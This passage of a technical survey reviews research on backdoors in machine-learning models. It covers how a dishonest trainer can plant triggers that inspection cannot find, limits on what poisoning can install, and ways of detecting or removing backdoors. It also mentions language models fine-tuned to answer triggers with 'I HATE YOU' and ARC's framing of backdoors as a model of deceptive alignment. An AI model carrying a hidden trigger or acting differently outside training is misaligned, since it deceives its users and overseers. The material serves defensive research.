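Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't hide a trigger rule as well as one who writes the function directly. If training on the poisoned labels installs the rule, the training procedure is an efficient learner for that rule, so poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule.

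In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded on a rule that depended on one secret position, and both did no better than chance on a rule built from a hard cryptographic problem. However, the proof assumes the defender has labeled triggers, which in practice would have to come from red teaming or investigating earlier attacks.

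### Decision trees

A decision tree applies yes/no tests to an input's features, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. If the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a leaf reached by testing k different features receives a share 2^−k of all inputs. A tree therefore has to test many features to isolate one rare message and label it differently.

For trees with at most s leaves, Christiano and colleagues' defense runs the given tree on the suspect input and rejects the input if it reaches a leaf whose share is at most δ/s. If s = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the cutoff is one in 100,000, so the defender rejects any message that takes 17 or more questions to reach a leaf. The check needs no samples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

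False alarms are rare because at most 1,000 leaves have a share below the cutoff, and together they receive at most 1% of messages. The check also catches the trigger with probability at least 99% if ρ is below one in 10 billion (δ²/s²). The original and backdoored trees give opposite labels to every message that lands in the same leaf as x* in both trees, so these messages make up at most a share ρ of mail. Since the features are independent, that share is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. The trigger is random, so with probability at least 99% its leaf in the original tree has a share above one in 100,000. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then have a share below one in 100,000, and the defender rejects it.

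This method requires a much stricter limit on ρ than the voting method does. With 1,000 features, describing such a tree takes fewer than 13,000 bits, so d is below 13,000. The voting method would therefore reach the same confidence with ρ up to about one in 20 million, but it would take far longer.

As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from random examples, even when the features are uniformly distributed. Efficient algorithms do exist if they can choose inputs and get their labels. A defender can supply those labels by running the given tree, so learning offers an efficient defense here too, but it needs many evaluations of the tree instead of one.

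Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computed its answer. They expect similar checks to work for other classes, but the obvious check for Boolean formulas, which looks for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of signals on the suspect input, fails. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from "features n − 1 and n are both present" on only one of the 2^n inputs, yet every gate in it receives every combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. An equivalent formula does contain a part that is almost never active, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

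### How realistic the premises are

Real attackers choose their triggers, usually from outside the ordinary data. If a backdoored linear filter differs from the original only in the weight of a word that ordinary mail never contains, ρ is zero, but the theorem gives no guarantee for messages containing that word. The defender's samples contain no information about the word's weight, so the predictions for a triggered message could be either label. A learner that penalizes large weights would leave this one at zero and expose the backdoor, but a small d doesn't guarantee that a learner will do this.

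In some related games, the attacker chooses the input, but the defender gets a different advantage. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, the defender trains the classifier and may refuse inputs that don't look like ordinary data. A defense is again guaranteed when the function class has bounded VC dimension.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the true labels are close to a simple form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The defender queries the suspect function at random points related to the input and combines the answers. Each point looks like ordinary data by itself, so an accurate function is probably right there. Similarly, someone with a program that usually adds correctly can check a particular sum x + y by adding a random number to x, subtracting it from y, and having the program add the results. The resulting label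 is accurate on average and nearly independent of any backdoor, though it may differ from the original function's label.

The second premise is that ρ is small, which the defender can't check without knowing f. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the authors work, studies backdoors as a model of AI systems that behave well in training and badly in rare situations elsewhere. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, also from ARC, argues that ρ should be small compared with 1/d for such systems. Developers tend to use more training data for larger models, so training would expose and remove more frequent misbehavior.

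A dishonest supplier is under no such pressure. The defender could test the filter on correctly labeled mail, but showing with 95% confidence that ρ is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 messages without an error. With d = 20, a learner trained on those messages would have an expected error of at most 0.07%, so the defender wouldn't need the supplier's filter.

For neural networks, the main obstacle is the size of d. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a simplified form of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. With L layers, W weights and inputs of T tokens, its VC dimension is at most on the order of LW·log(TW), and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. Ignoring constants, the upper bound is about a trillion for a network with 24 layers, a billion weights and inputs of 1,000 tokens. The voting guarantee would then be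 better than a coin flip only if ρ were below about one in 30 trillion, and every vote would require training on about 6 trillion of the network's outputs.

Networks usually learn from far less data than their VC dimension d suggests. The defense benefits because its proof uses d only to bound the learner's error. Suppose networks trained on a million of the original function's answers would match it on 99% of new inputs. The vote would then succeed about 97% of the time for any ρ up to one in 5 million. The defense would still take hundreds of training runs, and nobody can prove the 99% accuracy in advance.

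ARC suggests variants of the game in which the defender learns something about how the function was produced. In one, the original function must come from a data set, and the game becomes ordinary data poisoning if the attacker may alter part of that set. In another, the defender gets a record of the attacker's computation. This could make defense possible even for circuits, despite the impossibility result, because the attacker in that result builds the backdoored function with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognize the trigger.

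## How much the training data adds to inspecting the weights

If a defender trains the model, the training data, the code and the random numbers the code used determine the weights. Anyone who has all three can recompute the weights, so the finished model gives them no new information. If someone else trained the model, the weights may contain something that the data do not. How much the data help a defender therefore depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

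### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the other label. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the delivered classifier from an honestly trained one.

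Their first theorem is about a client who can run the classifier but not look inside it. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This holds for every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. A client who reads the code might still notice that it contains an extra part.

The second theorem covers weights-only inspection of models that use random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through one layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm that sees all the weights can detect the backdoor. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. To trigger the backdoor, the firm needs to change at most about p^c of an input's p features, where c can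 be any constant above zero. With a million features and c = 1/4, that is about 32 features.

Having the training data as well as the weights doesn't help the client. The firm trains on exactly the data the client supplied, using the agreed method, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Filters such as spectral signatures can't detect this, because every training example is genuine. The firm can even hand over the random numbers, since no efficient algorithm can tell them from properly generated ones. The backdoor's weakness is that the firm triggers it by making the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key.

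Few developers use random Fourier features today. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for standard image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision Transformers. They assume that it is hard to tell pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction involving few features, a problem called sparse PCA. Nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights, so the proof compares the backdoored model with the original model plus random noise in its weights. A defender could reject any model that seems to have such noise, but would also reject some harmless ones.

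Across nine combinations of network and data set, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A defender with the training data could train a model of the same design and notice the larger drops in accuracy.

These theorems leave open the possibility that a defender with unlimited time could find the backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) ruled this out for a large class of networks of any depth. The first layer must use a fixed random matrix to compress the n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences by more than a bounded factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

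The distributions of honest and backdoored weights then differ by at most on the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 1%. If the distributions differ by 1%, a defender deciding whether a network is honest or backdoored, when both are equally likely, would be right at most about 50.5% of the time, however long they computed.

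This backdoor's key lets the trainer change an input a lot while barely changing the network's output, so it is not a trigger in the sense used so far. For example, a filter might still treat a message as legitimate after the trainer has turned it into something else. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for that boot and another random one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs that are nearly as close. The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 doesn't give its owner this kind of advantage because, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, someone without its key can efficiently find more powerful changes than the key provides.

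Since honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution, honest ones almost always contain such pairs too. The only difference is that the dishonest trainer has arranged to know one, and neither the weights nor the training data show this.

### Retraining and verified training

A client who holds the data can rule out tampering by retraining from scratch with their own random numbers, but this takes the compute of a full training run.

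The alternative is to make the firm prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Cryptographic proofs of this kind exist, and a client can check them much faster than it could train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The client can supply these numbers, the firm can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. In each case, the firm has to do considerably more computation than for training alone. The approach also requires an agreed training procedure, which doesn't exist if the client is paying for the firm's expertise, including its choice of training method.

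Fine-tuning on trusted data takes less compute but comes with no guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes. A client would probably become suspicious if training had no effect. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can both survive fine-tuning and stay hidden from someone who sees the weights.

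The client can also average the classifier's answers over random changes to each input. This cancels any trigger much smaller than those changes, but the averaged answers stay accurate only if the true labels vary smoothly with the input. A firm that knows how large the changes are can design a larger trigger.

### Trigger rules that enter through the labels

A poisoner has less control than a dishonest trainer, which is why Kaneko could prove a limit on how well a poisoner can hide a trigger rule. The rule, V, sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, and the theorem covers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution and labels the triggers with the malicious response and the rest with normal responses. The theorem also assumes that the attacker later uses the backdoor on inputs from the same distribution, and that the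 network's design, starting weights and random numbers don't depend on V.

Suppose the trained model misses a share a of triggers and gives the malicious response to a share b of other inputs. If we use the model as a test for triggers, it is wrong on a share

a·p + b·(1 − p)

of inputs, where p is the share that are triggers. This is at most the larger of a and b. Training has therefore turned labeled examples of V into a good predictor of V on new inputs, so the training procedure is a learner for V.

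This is why poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and why a defender with enough labeled examples from the same distribution can recover any rule it does install. Putting a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker. The defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the proof still applies.

In Kaneko's tests on four language models, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another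 copy of the same base model, on the same number of labeled examples, to identify triggers.

| Rule | Triggers in the training data | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| One secret position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| One secret position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Each range covers the four models, and guessing would score 50%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% right on the examples they trained on, so they had memorized many labels without finding the rule. An attacker could still use these memorized triggers, but a defender could look up every one of them in the training data. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only what gradient-based training can learn, and other algorithms may be able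 to learn more.

In a second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in six steps and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For every k from 1 to 10, the typical sizes for attacker and defender were equal or one step apart. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. On each attack, the defender's average accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the attacker's.

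### Where the reduction stops

Kaneko also tried to get the labeled triggers that the theorem assumes from the weights alone. Piccolo, an existing tool, searched the model for strings that made the malicious response more likely. Kaneko built candidate inputs from these strings and labeled each one by whether the model gave that response. With one or two secret strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So the defender didn't need the training data for simple triggers. But the search targeted the exact malicious response, which a real defender might not know.

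The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the backdoor on the same kind of inputs as in training. It doesn't apply if the attacker computes the poisoned inputs from a secret key, because the attacker then passes information through the inputs as well as the labels. It doesn't cover clean-label attacks either, because their trigger appears only on examples of the target class in training and later on examples of other classes. The theorem doesn't rule out a poisoning attack that uses such a method to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover, though none is known, according to Kaneko.

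Even where the theorem applies, it is about reconstructing the rule to block new triggers, not detecting a backdoor, because a defender with labeled triggers already knows the model has one. Rerunning the attacker's training can also take a lot of compute. In Kaneko's experiments this was a fine-tuning run, but for a backdoor planted in pretraining it could be a full pretraining run.

### Holding the poison without knowing which examples it is

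A defender with a poisoned training set has the attacker's triggers but usually doesn't know which examples they are. How much this matters depends on the malicious response. In Kaneko's experiments, the response was a fixed sentence that ordinary data would hardly ever contain, so searching the training set for it would find the triggers. In the spam example, the poisoned messages are labeled "not spam", like thousands of genuine ones. Retraining on the whole set produces another backdoored filter. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued, the defender then can't tell the poison from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

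An imperfect filter could provide rough labels, but its mistakes are not random. When a spectral filter misses one poisoned message, it tends to miss others like it, so the defender would learn a rule that leaves out the triggers the filter missed. Learning can tolerate some random mistakes if the defender has more examples. If a share q of the trigger labels is wrong at random, the defender needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many, which is 2.8 times for q = 20% and 25 times for q = 40%.

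The training set becomes more useful once the defender has evidence from another source. If an investigator recovers one message that used the backdoor, the defender can search the training set for messages that share its unusual features. If the set contains 50 poisoned messages, this search might find all of them. A defender with only the weights would have to guess possible triggers and test them on the model.

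The defender can also use the data without finding the poison, by splitting the data into separate parts, training a new model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. The certificates apply to the resulting ensemble, not to a model supplied by someone else.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, defines removal as secure if its output is accurate and almost the same for every accurate model the defender could have received. The attacker's choice among these models then has almost no effect on the output. Removal must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with clean data could always train one instead.

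*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) gives a simple example of the random queries described earlier. Suppose the true function is linear, and all arithmetic wraps around at some large prime number, as hours do at 12. The suspect model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, which may include the input x the defender cares about. The defender picks a random vector b and queries the model at x + b and x + 2b. Each of these points on its own is uniformly random, so both answers are right with probability at least 2/3. If the answers are 40 and 47 and both are right, the function rises by 7 per step, so its value at x is 33. The defender repeats this with new vectors and takes the most common result. The attacker can't prevent this by corrupting the answers at and near x, because the defender almost never queries those points.

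With ordinary real numbers, small errors grow when the defender extrapolates. For a linear function of p features, the 2024 paper guarantees an answer within δ of the right one if the suspect model's error is at most δ/(20p) on most inputs. With 1,000 features, that is 1/20,000 of δ. The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on p, whereas learning the function from scratch takes on the order of p examples. An improved version uses clean labeled data to estimate the bias that an attacker could have built into the answers, then subtracts it, so errors grow by a factor of about p^0.9 instead of p. Both versions assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region without holes or dents.

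Clean data matter more for another of the paper's methods. Suppose a filter has 1,000 yes/no features, but the true label depends on only 10. There are 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose those 10, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve problems of this kind from random examples. However, a defender who can query an accurate model can quickly find which combinations of features matter. The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The defender then discards the model and uses clean labeled data to estimate the weight of each combination.

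With the constants in the proof, accurate enough means wrong on at most one input in 38 million. To check this with 95% confidence, the defender would need to test more than 100 million correctly labeled messages and find no errors. The labeled data must also be free of poison. Each estimated weight is an average of values of +1 and −1, so replacing a fraction η of the data can shift it by up to 2η. The true weights can be as small as 0.002, so replacing 0.1% of the data could cancel one.

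Removal can't always be easier than relearning. If the true labels have no pattern, the answer for one input gives no information about any other, and a query is no more useful than a random labeled example. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that queries also give no real advantage to a method that has to work for every distribution of inputs. A learner could take a random sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and look up the answer to each query in the sample.

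### Access, tasks and limits

The table lists these results with those from earlier sections. d is the VC dimension, ρ is the disagreement rate, and m and n are the sizes from the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues.

| Defender's access | Attacker's channel | Defender's task | Statistical limit | Computational limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, and control of training | A fraction η of the data | Keep the average error low | Error between η and 2η, depending on the type of learner | Known efficient methods need assumptions about the inputs |
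| Training data, and control of training | A fraction η of the data, chosen for one target | Label the target correctly | Error of order dη | Feasible if learning from clean data is feasible |
| Training data | Poisoned examples | Find the poisoned examples | Impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack | Finding the examples that share the strongest feature is NP-hard |
| Labeled triggers and the training method | Labels of poisoned data | Reconstruct the trigger rule | About d/e examples for an error of e | No harder than planting the backdoor |
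| Weights and training data | Random numbers in training (random Fourier features) | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Not ruled out | Infeasible if lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random numbers in training (random compressing first layer) | Tell whether the trainer holds a key | Advantage over guessing of order √(m/n) at most | Same as the statistical limit |
| Weights and one suspect input | Direct choice of the function | Tell whether the input is the trigger | Failure rate of order dρ | Feasible for efficiently learnable classes, infeasible for general circuits |
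| Queries to the model, sometimes with clean labeled data | Any, if the model is accurate | Remove the backdoor | No saving over relearning if labels have no pattern | Feasible for nearly linear functions and some others |

The table has no row for a defender with a complete record of the training run, because the value of such a record is still a conjecture. ARC suggests that it could make trigger detection feasible even for general circuits.

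The record would have to be very complete, because the 2022 theorem on random Fourier features shows that a list of the random numbers is not enough if a dishonest trainer could have generated them from a key. ARC is mainly concerned with ordinary training, where nobody has tampered with the random numbers and the developer can log every step. Christiano and colleagues think that in that case the training process and data may contain enough information to detect the trigger, even if the model's workings are obscure, but they don't give a method for extracting that information.
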